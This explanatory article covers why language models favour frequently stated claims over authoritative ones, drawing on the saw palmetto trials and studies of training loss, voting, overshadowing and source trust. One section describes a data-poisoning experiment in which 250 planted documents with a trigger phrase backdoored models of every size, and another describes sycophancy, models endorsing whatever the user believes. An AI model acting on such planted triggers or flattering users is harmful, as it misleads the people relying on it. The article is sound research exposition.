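# Frequency versus authority in language model answers

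## What does it mean for frequency to outweigh authority?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn to write by predicting the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents, much of it from the web. On some questions, the most common answer in these documents is a myth, a fad or a practice that experts have abandoned, while the best-supported answer appears in a few guidelines, reviews or manuals. Frequency outweighs authority when a model repeats the common answer even though its training text also contained the better-supported one.

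One example is saw palmetto, an extract from the berries of a dwarf palm (*Serenoa repens*). Men use it for the urinary symptoms of an enlarged prostate, and *A Case of Drug-Induced Liver Injury Associated With Saw Palmetto* lists it among the most widely consumed herbal products in the world. American shoppers spent $26.1 million on it in mainstream stores in 2024 and another $8.2 million in natural-food stores, according to *US Sales of Herbal Supplements Increase 5.4% in 2024* (Smith, Lang and Craft, 2025).

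The trials give these men little reason to buy saw palmetto. Franco, Trivisonno, Sgarbossa and colleagues (2023), in *Serenoa repens for the treatment of lower urinary tract symptoms*, reviewed 27 trials with 4,656 men for Cochrane, an international organisation that pools the results of medical studies. In the most reliable trials, men who took saw palmetto for three to six months scored 0.9 points better on a 35-point symptom scale than men on placebo. Hammer and Thiede (2024), in *Saw Palmetto for the Treatment of Lower Urinary Tract Symptoms*, explain that the reviewers considered 3 points the smallest worthwhile improvement. After a year or more, the difference was practically zero. Franco and colleagues rated both results as high-certainty.

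*Frequency* is the number of times the training text states a view, counting copies and paraphrases. A press release that fifty sites reprint adds fifty to the count. Frequency differs from fame, although the two often go together. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026), which measures fame by Wikipedia page views, describes a multiple-choice question on which the model DeepSeek-V2-Lite picked Marguerite of Valois, the best-known wrong option, over the correct but less famous Marie de' Medici. The model could make this error even if no document in its training text stated the wrong answer.

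*Authority* is the standing a source earns from how its claim was reached. A systematic review has it because the reviewers searched for all the relevant trials and graded their flaws, and official documentation has it because the people who maintain the software wrote it. A blog post on a famous hospital's website may have less authority than the hospital's reputation suggests. The *corpus majority* is the answer that appears most often in the training text, or corpus. A *conflict question* is one where the corpus majority differs from the authoritative answer.

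Whether saw palmetto works is very probably a conflict question. Web pages saying it works probably outnumber Cochrane's single review, because every seller needs a product page. This majority is inferred from sales, not from a count of pages.

### How a model arrives at an answer

A language model handles text as tokens, short chunks that are often a word or part of one. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the developer runs a huge body of text through the model and adjusts its internal numbers, the weights, so that it gives a higher probability to whichever token comes next. Lin (2026) explains in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that this produces a set of probabilities for possible continuations, not a store of ready-made replies. Fine-tuning then trains the model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as good responses to instructions.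 Lin stresses that fine-tuning changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge, so it does not add a separate fact-checker between those weights and the user.

Decoding turns the probabilities into words. The program can sample, so that less probable continuations sometimes appear, or it can use greedy decoding and always take the most probable one. Lin uses this step to correct the slogan that language models give "the average of the internet," because the output depends on the prompt and the decoding method as well as on what the model learned. Suppose, to simplify, that a model gives 60% probability to the answer that saw palmetto helps and 40% to the answer that it does no better than placebo. A user who asks many times will see both answers under sampling, but only the first under greedy decoding, even though the model gave the second a 40% probability.

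A model's stored knowledge is whatever it can answer from its weights alone. In retrieval, a program fetches documents when a question is asked and places them in the prompt. These documents can conflict with the model's stored knowledge. In an example from *Conflicts in Texts* (Liu and Roth, 2025), a model's stored knowledge has Andy Jassy as head of Amazon Web Services, while a document in the prompt names Matt Garman, who took over in June 2024. Stored knowledge goes out of date because the weights stop changing when training ends. A model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which its training text covers little or nothing.

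A model's stored knowledge can also contradict itself. Augenstein (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, uses the term intra-memory conflict for contradictory versions of a fact in the training data, which can leave a model uncertain and unstable. One would expect this on conflict questions, so a model influenced by frequency will not always give the same wrong answer. It may waver between two answers, both of which people have written.

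### Wrong answers with other causes

A model can be wrong for reasons that have nothing to do with majorities, and on the screen the result may look the same.

The correct fact may never have been in the training text, or may have appeared so rarely that the model retained nothing. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025), a study of how models generate academic references, starts from the hypothesis that models reproduce highly cited papers more reliably and invent plausible references in place of rarely cited ones. Low frequency can therefore lead to a wrong answer even when no popular claim competes with the correct one. Asking about the authoritative source by name helps to distinguish a fact the model never retained from one that a more common claim outweighed. If a model can report what Cochrane's reviewers concluded about saw palmetto, yet recommends the extract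 when a man asks what to take, then it had retained the conclusion but answered with the more common claim. If no phrasing elicits the review's conclusion, the model more likely never retained it.

A model can seem to favor frequent claims over authoritative ones when its training data predates the authoritative source. On November 19, 2026, Cochrane's *New evidence questions benefits of turmeric for knee arthritis* announced a review of nine studies with 1,245 people. The reviewers found that turmeric supplements may give little or no pain relief that matters to patients, though they considered the evidence uncertain. Earlier systematic reviews had generally suggested a benefit, so a model with a cutoff before that date that recommends turmeric for knee arthritis agrees with the authoritative evidence of the time. Comparing the date of the evidence with the model's cutoff, or asking a model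 with a later cutoff, can help identify this kind of error. The two causes are hard to distinguish for a while after publication, because few sources have repeated the new finding. The saw palmetto review is a clearer test because it dates from June 2023.

Models also invent details. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reports that when three popular models were asked for the title of the computer scientist Adam Kalai's dissertation, none gave the correct title or year. The paper argues on theoretical grounds that the usual training objectives would lead to errors even if the training text contained none, so deleting every myth from the corpus would not stop models from inventing details. Invented details tend to vary. The same model asked again, or another model, may give a different title that a web search will not find. By contrast, an error that comes from the corpus majority can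 be traced to existing text, and models trained on similar text should tend to share it.

A model may also agree with the user, which researchers call sycophancy. Developers often fine-tune models on the preferences of human raters, and people like to hear that they are right. Varying the opinion in the prompt can reveal sycophancy. If a model endorses saw palmetto for a man who says he swears by it, and dismisses it for a man who says it is a waste of money, the user's opinion is determining the answer. An answer that follows the corpus majority should still appear when the prompt expresses no opinion.

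### Why the majority is usually a good guide

Most statements that people repeat are true. Even among careless writers, the correct answer tends to be the most common one, because their mistakes differ. Krestnikov (2026) sets out the arithmetic in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*. If half of the statements on a question are correct and the other half are split equally among *N* different errors, a model that merely reproduces these frequencies gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5 and each error 0.5/*N*. With ten kinds of error, the correct answer is ten times as probable as any other, so greedy decoding picks it every time, even if the model has no preference for truth.

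Krestnikov also tested whether models prefer correct answers more than frequency matching would predict. The experiment trained small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. It measured the probability of the correct solution as a share of the combined probability of that solution and every error that could have occurred, so pure frequency matching would score 50%. With random errors, a model with 86 million weights scored 59.0%, and three smaller ones showed no preference. When one false rule produced all the errors for a given type of problem, the score was slightly below 50% at all four sizes, which Krestnikov attributes to the length of the answers. Models did prefer the correct answer to one false rule of a different design, so consistency alone does not explain the results, and findings from algebra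 may not apply to health advice. But a popular myth resembles the single false rule in that everyone who believes it makes the same mistake.

The web's accuracy varies by subject. Liu and Roth cite a finding that Google returns conflicting evidence for 25% of unambiguous factual questions. *Credibility, Accuracy, and Comprehensiveness of Readily Available Internet-Based Information* covers 685 treatment recommendations on 62 websites for peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries to the legs. The reviewers judged 81.2% of the recommendations accurate and 1.5% inaccurate, with most of the rest unclear. Only 15 of the sites listed references. A model that ignored every page without outward signs of authority, such as references, would have discarded much accurate advice.

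*Online Information About the Effectiveness of Shoulder Surgery* examined web pages about two common operations, rotator cuff repair and subacromial decompression. At least 80% of the pages on each operation mentioned benefits, and fewer than half mentioned harms. The researchers concluded that most of the online information did not accurately portray the best available evidence.

A majority is good evidence when its members judged independently and recently. The popularity of a myth is not good evidence, because people copy myths from one another. TruthfulQA, a well-known test of language models, targets such misconceptions. An *imitative falsehood* is a false answer that a model gives because people often write it.

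Commercial promotion creates the same problem, with businesses funding the repetition. *Using artificial intelligence (AI) to assess the prevalence of false or misleading health-related claims* describes a collection of 20,562 pages from the websites of complementary-therapy clinics in Britain. The list of claims that an AI system flagged as false or misleading, with its reasons, fills 2,370 pages. Although these are only an AI system's judgements, the list gives an idea of how much text a trade can generate. Smith and colleagues report that influencers promoted turmeric in 2024 for its supposed power to "flush out toxins", and that its mainstream sales in the United States rose from $15.7 million in 2015 to nearly $141.8 million that year.

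The most frequent answer can also be out of date, as with questions about medical treatments and software. Articles recommending a treatment stay online after doctors stop prescribing it, and old tutorials still show a function after the software's maintainers have replaced it. Most of these pages were correct when they were written, but they still add to the count for the old answer.

### When the authority is wrong

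An authoritative source can be wrong, as saw palmetto also shows. An earlier edition of the same Cochrane review, *Serenoa repens for benign prostatic hyperplasia* (2002), covered 21 trials with 3,139 men. It concluded that the extract gave "mild to moderate improvement" and worked about as well as finasteride, a standard drug. Its pooled figure for the urinary symptom score against placebo came from a single study. The American Urological Association also changed its position. According to *Role of Phytotherapy in the Management of BPH*, its 2003 guideline allowed for "modest" efficacy, and its current one concludes there is no effect. A language model that always deferred to the most authoritative source would have recommended saw palmetto in 2003.

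Today's authorities do not all agree either. Hammer and Thiede report that Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence tells doctors not to offer herbal treatments for these symptoms. The European Association of Urology's 2023 guidelines weakly recommend saw palmetto for men who want to avoid the side effects of stronger medicines, but they did not include the 2023 Cochrane findings. A newer systematic review, *Efficacy and safety of Serenoa repens in benign prostatic disorders*, covers sixteen studies from 2020 to 2025 and reports better symptom scores in several trials. It mixes randomised trials with observational and open-label studies, which are weaker evidence because patients' expectations and other differences between groups can produce an apparent benefit. Hammer and Thiede note that the few favourable studies in the Cochrane review had industry funding, very few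 participants or gains too small to matter.

Cochrane's current conclusion is the stronger one on this evidence because of the size and quality of the trials, and Cochrane's reputation adds little. A model should therefore be judged on how it weighs evidence, not on whether it defers to institutions. A good answer to the man with the enlarged prostate would tell him that the best trials found no useful effect, that some European urologists still allow the treatment as a mild option, and that its sellers promise more than either the trials or the urologists support. Telling him only that Cochrane is against the treatment would match the authoritative answer but leave him no way to judge that answer.

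## Why does training favour the view that is stated most often?

Pretraining scores a model on how well it predicts text, regardless of whether the text is true. The score, called the cross-entropy loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave each token, averaged over all tokens. A token given a probability of 1 has a loss of 0, one given 0.5 has a loss of 0.69, and one given 0.01 has a loss of 4.6. Training adjusts the weights to lower the average.

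Suppose that 1,000 documents discuss an invented remedy, and that each contains the same sentence about it. In 900 documents the sentence ends with "works", and in 100 it ends with "fails". If the model gives "works" a probability of *q* and "fails" the remaining 1 − *q*, its average loss on that last word is

−0.9 ln *q* − 0.1 ln(1 − *q*)

The slope of this expression is zero when 0.9/*q* = 0.1/(1 − *q*), which gives *q* = 0.9 and a loss of 0.325. A model that gave both endings the same probability would have a loss of 0.693. A model that gave "works" a probability of 0.99 would do a little better on the 900 documents but much worse on the other 100, for an average loss of 0.470. A model that gave "works" a probability of only 0.1 would have a loss of 2.083, more than six times the minimum. Training would push that model towards 0.9 even if the remedy were useless.

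The same holds for any number of possible answers. The loss is the sum of the text's entropy and a penalty. The entropy measures how varied the text is, and the model cannot change it. The penalty reaches zero only when the model's probabilities equal the frequencies in the text.

A real model never reaches this minimum exactly, because the same weights have to predict billions of other sentences. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* gives a reason to expect it to come close. If a model's high probabilities were all too high by the same factor, scaling them down would lower the loss, and training should find such a simple correction. The paper reprints an OpenAI chart showing that the pretrained version of GPT-4 (2023) was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, meaning that the answers it gave a 70% probability were right about 70% of the time. Reinforcement learning, a later stage that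 rewards whole answers, may change this pattern, so the figure of 0.9 describes a model fresh from pretraining and may not hold for a finished chatbot.

Reproducing a disagreement in the training text is a different failure from inventing an answer. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved that a calibrated model must invent at a certain rate when asked for arbitrary facts that tend to appear only once in the training text. They found no such statistical reason for invention when facts appear more than once. In the example, the model has seen both answers many times, so their proof gives no reason to expect it to invent one.

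Decoding can then increase the majority view's share. If 90% of the documents say "works", greedy decoding gives that answer every time, while ordinary sampling gives it 90% of the time. Many programs also have a temperature setting, which raises each probability to the power of one divided by the temperature and rescales the results to add up to 1. At a temperature of 0.5, this squares the probabilities to 0.81 and 0.01, so after rescaling "works" comes up 0.81/0.82 of the time, or about 98.8%, and the minority view's share falls from 10% to about 1.2%.

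### How the wording of a question changes the majority

A model predicts each word from the words before it, so its predictions depend on how often each view appears in similar contexts. Suppose 80 of the 1,000 documents are formal in style, and 60 of these say the remedy fails. Among the other 920, only 40 say so. A model that can tell the two styles apart minimises its average loss by giving "works" a probability of 25% after formal text and 95.7% after informal text. This reduces the loss from 0.325 to 0.210, so training favours a model that learns the difference.

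Greedy decoding now gives "fails" to someone who asks in the style of a medical journal and "works" to someone who asks in the style of a forum, though the overall count is still 900 to 100. This is one way a model can hold the authoritative answer and still give most people the common one, since most people do not write like a journal. The example assumes that the model separates the styles perfectly, which real models will not do. Earlier work cited by Krestnikov found that models follow the more formal side of a conflict, though a formal style is easy to fake.

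### Why copied errors defeat a majority vote

Matching the frequencies in the text would do little harm if the majority were nearly always right. Majority voting works only if each voter does better than chance and the voters' errors are not highly correlated, according to *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), a study of decisions that combine human and machine judgement. If 101 writers each have an independent 60% chance of being right about a yes-or-no question, their majority is right about 98% of the time. But if only one of them looked into the question and the other 100 copied the answer, the majority is right 60% of the time.

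Most subjects lie between these extremes. *Odds Law* (2026), a mathematical paper on how groups of problem-solvers become reliable, calculates how many independent voters a correlated group is equivalent to. For *n* voters whose votes have a correlation of γ, the number is *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)γ). At a correlation of 0.1, a thousand voters are equivalent to about ten independent ones.

Correlation alone makes a crowd less informative but doesn't make it wrong. The majority tends to be wrong when a shared influence pulls each person's accuracy below one half. Suppose a myth does this on one question in five, and people are right more often than not on the rest. *Odds Law* proves that as the crowd grows, its majority will still be wrong on that one question in five. Training on more web pages would not help with those questions either, if the new pages came from people who had heard the same myth.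 A developer can delete exact copies of a text before training, but paraphrases are harder to catch.

The same arithmetic limits how much we gain by asking a model several times and taking the most common answer. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) measured how strongly models' errors correlate on tasks such as checking facts and telling true answers from plausible misconceptions. Across repeated samples from the same model, the median correlation between errors was 1.00, and a majority vote of three answers was hardly more accurate than a single answer.

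Taking a majority vote across different models does not guarantee an improvement. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions. The paper attributes this to shared misconceptions, often prompted by an attractive wrong option. The option could be attractive because it is common in legal writing or because of the question's wording, and the scores do not distinguish between these causes.

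### Scattered errors against one shared error

Krestnikov's experiments show how training treats two kinds of error. The training text paired a correct and a false solution to every problem in arithmetic, factoring, equations and differentiation. In one version, the errors were scattered. For instance, a false solution might simplify 6x + 15 − 4x to 2x + 11 instead of 2x + 15. In the other version, all the false solutions to a type of problem came from one wrong rule, such as multiplying out *a*(*b* + *c*) as *ab* + *c*.

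The correct solution had a 59.0% share against scattered errors in the model with 86 million weights, where frequency matching would give 50%. On a second set of problems, its share was 59.4%. The measure counts every error that the program could have generated for a problem, about 12 on average in the first set.

The smaller models scored 18.6%, 31.6% and 44.1%. Much of the shortfall probably arises because small models spread some probability over answers they have never seen, and the measure counts all of it as error. In a related test with no false solutions in the training text, the smallest model, with 3.5 million weights, gave the correct answer a share of only 64.1%, compared with 99.7% for the largest. The small models could therefore have had a slight preference for the truth that the measure missed, even though their scores suggest a preference for errors.

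Against the single wrong rule, the models preferred the correct solution in 46.7% to 49.3% of pairs when both solutions were the same length. Later runs with models of up to 3.08 billion weights showed the same contrast, with 54.5% to 56.8% against random errors and about 50% against one rule. Krestnikov also tested consistent errors in ordinary prose, replacing every "France" with "Japan" and every "Paris" with "Tokyo" in Wikipedia paragraphs and mixing the altered paragraphs with the originals in equal numbers. The models preferred the true paragraph in 46% to 49% of pairs. The only false rule that lost to the correct answer corrupted just the first multiplication in a solution. The models preferred the correct answer in 55.6% of those pairs, and Krestnikov has no measured explanation for the difference.

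The difference also appeared in the answers the models generated. Under greedy decoding, the 86-million-parameter model solved 52.8% of new problems after training with scattered errors and 35.5% after training with the single rule.

These results are for equal frequencies. Krestnikov also varied the proportions, using the 3.5-million-weight model and a version of the text in which each problem appeared only once, solved either correctly or incorrectly. The model preferred the false answer in 72% of pairs when the wrong rule supplied 60% of the solutions, and in 90% of pairs when it supplied 80%. On this evidence, a consistent error can compete with the correct rule when both are equally common, and the model usually prefers the error when it is modestly more common.

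Scattered errors had a different effect when they outnumbered correct solutions. In a further test with the 86-million-weight model, each problem appeared once with its correct solution and one, two or four times with different errors.

| False solutions per problem | Correct share expected from frequency alone | Correct share measured |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 56.3% |
| 2 | 33.3% | 44.9% |
| 4 | 20.0% | 36.1% |

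The figure in the first row is below 59.0% because this test used a looser selection of problems. In every row, the correct answer did better than its frequency would predict. The gap widens down the table, but less so when all the answers have the same length. Krestnikov concludes only that the preference for the correct answer does not shrink as errors are added.

With four errors per problem, the correct answer no longer has a majority, but it may still be the most probable single answer. The errors share the remaining 63.9%. If the four that appeared in training split this evenly, each would have about 16%, and greedy decoding would choose the correct answer.

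How much the errors agree can therefore matter more than how many there are. For example, a hundred people who each misremember a dose differently would distort a model's answer less than thirty who repeat the same wrong dose. The most direct evidence comes from Krestnikov's smallest model, using two sets of training text that were both 80% wrong. When the errors were scattered, the model preferred the correct answer to a sampled error in 63.8% of pairs, though in a single run. When the errors all followed one rule, it preferred the correct answer in 9.6%.

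### How pairwise tests exaggerate the preference for truth

Researchers usually test models trained on contradictory text by comparing a correct answer with one false answer. This test overstates a model's preference for truth when the errors vary. If half the training text gives the correct answer and the other half gives various wrong ones, a model that only matches frequencies gives the correct answer half the probability and splits the rest among the errors. The correct answer then wins every pairwise comparison, even though the errors together are just as probable.

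Krestnikov measured the exaggeration. In the 86-million-weight model, the correct answer had 59.0% of the probability against all possible errors and 77.6% against only the error that had appeared in training. It also won 87.4% of pairwise comparisons. Relative to the 50% baseline, the last two figures make the advantage look three to four times as large as the first does. Comparisons with a single wrong rule avoid this problem because the rule produces only one false answer, so the probability of error isn't divided among several.

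The first version of Krestnikov's own paper relied on the flawed test. It argued that models favour the truth because one correct rule compresses better than a collection of unrelated mistakes. Its main evidence was that replacing one wrong rule with two raised the correct answer's wins from 47% to 79% of pairs. On the better measure, the correct share was 47.9% with one wrong rule and 47.8% with two, so the second rule had only divided the errors' probability. Another experiment, which gave the wrong rule more and more constants to memorise, failed in the same way.

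The current version withdraws the claims that models prefer the truth more strongly as the false system becomes more complicated to describe, that they prefer consistent errors to the truth when both are equally frequent, and that a preference for truth appears at every model size. The apparent preference for consistent errors turned out to be an effect of their shorter answers. Compression remains in the title as a motivation, but the experiments did not confirm it.

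The better measure, the correct share, fell to between 43% and 45% in a test where the model could learn to predict the false answers. A digit in each problem determined which of ten wrong amounts the false answer would add. The correct answer still had nearly twice the probability of the false answer that fit this pattern. Krestnikov did not use identical problems in the two conditions, so the low share may also mean that these models had learned the arithmetic less well.

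Even the largest of these models is far smaller than a commercial one, and Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial systems. The results also come from mathematics, where a model can learn multiplication and work out the correct answer to a new problem. This may be why the correct answer has an advantage over random errors. A model can't use a rule to work out the results of saw palmetto trials from the name, so the advantage could be smaller or absent for medical facts.

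### Common facts that displace rarer ones

A common statement can also displace the answer to a different but similar question. In *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that was asked for a famous singer in North Korea and named Kim Jong Un, because "North Korea" outweighed "singer". They call this knowledge overshadowing, and it can happen even when every sentence in the training text is true.

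Researchers measured this effect by training models from scratch on sequences of random tokens. Two groups of sequences shared most of their tokens but differed in part of the prompt and in the ending, much as "Happy New" leads to "Year" and "Happy Groundhog" leads to "Day". One group was more common than the other. The researchers counted how often the model gave the common ending to the rarer prompt, and divided this by how often it gave that ending to the common prompt.

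The error rate, *R*, rose linearly with the logarithm of each of three quantities. The first was relative popularity, *P*, the ratio of common to rare sequences, which ranged from 2:1 to 100:1. For popularity, the law is *R* = α log(*P*/*P*c), where α and *P*c are constants fitted to the data. Raising *P* from 2:1 to 10:1 therefore increases the error rate by as much as raising it from 10:1 to 50:1. The law cannot hold indefinitely, because a model cannot give the common ending more than 100% of the time.

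The second quantity was the length of the whole prompt relative to its distinguishing part. A single important word is easier to miss in a long question. OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o gave a dead cat placed in Schrödinger's box a 0% chance of being alive when the box was opened. When the prompt described the box at greater length, it gave 50%, the answer to the familiar puzzle in which the cat starts out alive. The third quantity was model size, and larger models made more of these errors.

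Curves fitted to the random sequences predicted the error rates of models fine-tuned on invented facts with an average relative error of 8.0%. Zhang and colleagues could not test the law properly on web text, because nobody can count every wording of a real-world fact.

The rarer knowledge was often still in the model. Zhang and colleagues built a decoding method that hides the distinguishing word, computes what the model would predict without it, and subtracts that prediction's influence from the real one. On one of their tests, this raised the score of Llama-2-7b-chat, a small open model, from 20.8% to 46.8%. Generating several answers and keeping the most consistent one lowered the score to 16.4%. The researchers suggest that selecting for consistency may reinforce the popular answer.

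Overshadowing errors point to incomplete learning. They do not follow from the loss argument, because a model at the minimum loss would use the word "Groundhog" and get the ending right, however rare the phrase was. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025) found evidence for incomplete learning in *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky* by following models through training. Early on, the common sequences contributed most of the loss, so learning them reduced it fastest, and the overshadowing rate often climbed to nearly 100%. Once the model had learned them, the rare sequences made up more of the remaining loss. The model then learned those too, and the rate fell to zero.

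This complicates the law, particularly for model size. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, larger models began overshadowing sooner but also recovered faster, so whether a larger model looks worse depends on when the researcher stops training. Larger datasets slowed the recovery. These results are hard to reconcile with those of Zhang and colleagues, who report training their models until they converged and still found the errors. Huang and colleagues suggest that commercial-scale models remain partly overshadowed because their training text is too large and varied for every rare fact to get enough attention, but they did not test this at that scale.

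### Counting facts in real text

Random sequences make counting easy but lack the variety of ordinary writing. In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) trained 12 models on English Wikipedia after marking where the text mentions each of some 7 million people, places and other entities. They also marked indirect mentions, such as "the team" in a passage about the Buffalo Bills. Researchers can therefore look up how often the two entities in a fact appeared together in the text a model has been trained on.

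The number of passages containing a fact was a better predictor of accuracy for the largest model, which had 1 billion weights, than the subject's popularity on Wikipedia. Larger models were better at recalling facts found in at least 100 passages, but little better at recalling rarer ones.

Frequency did not fully determine which facts the model knew. Gottesman and colleagues tested the largest model every 20,000 training steps and found that it both learned and forgot common facts more often than rare ones. Summed over the intervals, it forgot 5.2% of the facts that had appeared in more than 1,000 passages and learned 8% of those that had appeared in between 1 and 10. Wording may be part of the explanation, since the common facts the model got right had appeared with both names written out, rather than with a pronoun or description, more often than those it got wrong. These are correlations.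 Wikipedia also contains few open contradictions, so the results concern how well a model retains a fact more than how it chooses between rival claims.

### Two versions of a fact in one model

When the training text contains rival claims, a model can keep both. In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) further trained four open models on short biographies of invented people. They included two biographies for 1,000 of these people, differing in one detail, such as the university the person attended. When prompted to complete the detail, each model gave the second version for about half of the 1,000 people, as frequency matching would predict.

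The researchers then used a technique called the logit lens to see how the answer formed inside the models. A language model processes its input through a stack of layers, and the logit lens shows what it would predict if it stopped at a given layer. They compared a version of GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, trained on contradictory biographies with one trained without them. Both grew more certain at the same pace until about layer 40, after which the first version became less certain as a second answer gained probability. The other three models also showed the conflict in their last few layers.

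Pham and colleagues identified the attention heads, small components that carry information from earlier words, that contributed most to the version the model had not given. Amplifying the output of these heads fivefold switched the answer to that version in 84% to 99% of cases, depending on the model. They found no set of heads dedicated to settling conflicts. They suggest that separate groups of components retrieve each version, and that the model gives the version whose group the prompt activates more strongly.

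Models may store both answers to a conflict question in the same way, but the evidence for real facts is weaker. On a set of real-world conflicts, the same intervention worked in 48% to 78% of cases, and fewer heads supported only one version. The researchers also introduced the contradictions through a short period of extra training, and conflicts that build up during pretraining may be stored differently.

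### Rare claims that nothing contradicts

A claim needs few copies if no other text competes with it. The clearest evidence comes from research on data poisoning, in which an attacker plants documents in a model's training text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. They added documents that began with ordinary text, continued with an unusual trigger phrase and ended in gibberish, so that the models would write gibberish after the phrase but write normally otherwise.

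Making a model produce gibberish after a trigger took about the same number of planted documents at every model size. A hundred documents were not enough, but 250 worked on all the models, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the tokens in the largest model's training text. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

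The loss argument explains why such a tiny fraction can be enough. The trigger phrase appeared only in the planted documents, so gibberish followed it every time. Adding clean text makes the phrase rarer but does not change what comes after it. Similarly, the prediction in the remedy example depends on how often "works" follows in similar contexts, and documents about other subjects hardly affect it.

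Souly and colleagues tested a trigger phrase, not a factual claim, so their figure of 250 is not an estimate of how many web pages it takes to establish a myth. A false claim about a well-known drug would also have to compete with everything else written about that drug. But if only the company that sells a new supplement has described it, a few hundred copies of the company's claims could be all the information about it in a model's training data.

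## Can a model learn which sources to trust?

Text on the web usually contains some clue to its origin. A newspaper report names the paper, a journal article opens with an abstract, and a forum post may contain spelling mistakes. Krestnikov's models had no such clues because the correct and false solutions were in the same format. A model that learned which kinds of text tend to be right could give a guideline more weight than a forum post, and the number of copies of a claim would then matter less.

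Several experiments suggest that models can learn to some degree which sources to trust. They seem to learn this from how often a kind of text agrees with the rest of the training text, which limits how much it helps on conflict questions.

### A preference for formal writing

In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) invented 1,000 people and gave each a birth date, birthplace, university, major and employer. They then created a second version of each person, changing all five details. The two versions were written in different styles, such as a newspaper report and a novel. Each version had five differently worded texts, so neither appeared more often.

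The researchers fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B, an open model from Meta, on these texts. They then compared the probabilities it gave to pairs of short statements, one from each version. A model with no preference would favour each style in about half the pairs. Each person had only one rival version, so this test avoids the problem Krestnikov found in pairwise comparisons.

| Comparison | Pairs in which the first style won |
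|---|---|
| Newspaper against novel | 63.9% |
| Scientific report against novel | 61.8% |
| Newspaper against social media | 60.7% |
| Good spelling against poor spelling | 59.5% |
| Scientific report against social media | 59.1% |
| Newspaper against scientific report | 50.3% |
| Social media against novel | 50.2% |

The results behind these averages varied widely by type of fact. The model preferred the newspaper version to the novel's for 80.1% of birth dates but only 55.0% of employers. It preferred the version with good spelling for 74.5% of birth dates and 48.1% of university majors, so for some types of fact it had no preference.

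The newspaper version still won 64.8% of pairs when Li and colleagues rewrote the plain test statements in the style of a novel. They did this to check whether it had been winning because the statements looked more like newspaper text than like fiction. The preference for newspapers over social media also grew with model size in Pythia, a family of open models, and reached 77.3% in the version with 6.9 billion weights. Two Chinese models showed a weaker preference, 57.2% and 60.1%, on Chinese translations of the texts. When documents in a prompt conflict, models also rank government sources above newspapers, and newspapers above individuals and social media, according to *Whose Facts Win?* (2026).

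### How agreement with other texts creates a preference

Li and colleagues suspected that the preference came from pretraining. If newspapers agree with other texts more often than novels do, a model could learn that newspaper style is a sign of information worth learning. To test this with sources the model had never seen, they had GPT-4 invent two groups of newspaper names, A and B. Each biography opened with "According to" and one of these names.

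For some of the invented people, the training text contained conflicting biographies from a group A newspaper and a group B newspaper, plus ten texts without a named source, each agreeing with one of the two. In the most lopsided version, nine of the ten agreed with A. The researchers tested the model on the other invented people, for whom the training text contained only the two conflicting biographies.

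When the extra texts had split evenly, the model showed almost no preference. The more of them agreed with group A, the more often the model favoured A's version of the people in the test. It had learned from one set of people that A was usually in the majority, and applied this to another set. The same thing happened when the only clue was whether an invented publication's volume number was above or below 1,000, so the model could learn from clues other than a familiar name.

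The preference for newspaper style was just as easy to change. Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with newspaper and novel styles in place of the invented names. When the extra texts supported both styles equally, the preference for newspapers disappeared. When nine of the ten extra texts agreed with the novels, the model preferred the novels' version, even for new people.

A model that seems to respect authority may therefore be estimating how often a kind of text agrees with the majority. Suppose that journal articles agree with the majority on 95% of questions and forum posts on 70%, and that their disagreements with it are independent. If an article and a post conflict, and one of them matches the majority, the odds that it is the article are 0.95 × 0.30 to 0.05 × 0.70, or a probability of 89%. On a question that few people have written about, a model would do well to follow the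 article, because majorities are usually right.

The same calculation can go badly wrong in a field where most popular text is mistaken. Suppose sellers write most of the pages about herbal remedies, so their pages agree with the majority on 90% of questions and journal articles on only 40%. When a seller's page and a journal article disagree, the probability that the journal matches the majority falls to 7%. A model that learned these rates for herbal remedies alone would count each correction a journal made against it. A model that learned one rate for all subjects would do better, because it would also take into account the journals' record in anatomy and chemistry. Li and colleagues used only biographies, so their results do not settle how far a preference learned in one subject extends to another.

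Their tests also gave both sides the same number of texts about each person. A 64% preference under those conditions is weak evidence that one Cochrane review could outweigh fifty product pages.

### How a source's record affects later learning

A source's record can also change how much a model learns from it in later training. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2024) calls this implicit meta-learning. Meta-learning means learning how to learn, and it is implicit because ordinary training produces it.

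Their main experiment fine-tuned a Pythia model with 2.8 billion weights on questions about famous people, replacing each name with a random string. For example, a question might ask what "xyz" did, and the answer would be "queen". Separate training examples, called definitions, linked the strings to names, as in "xyz Cleopatra". Each definition also carried one of two meaningless tags. Definitions with one tag always matched the answers elsewhere in the training text, while definitions with the other never did. To learn which tag was reliable, the model had to connect separate documents.

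In a second stage, the researchers trained the model on definitions of new strings, without any questions. A third of the definitions carried the reliable tag, a third the unreliable one and a third a new tag, for comparison. All of the definitions were correct, but the model answered later questions better when the definition had carried the reliable tag rather than the unreliable one. Nothing in the second stage rewarded this difference, and the model predicted the text of all the definitions about equally well.

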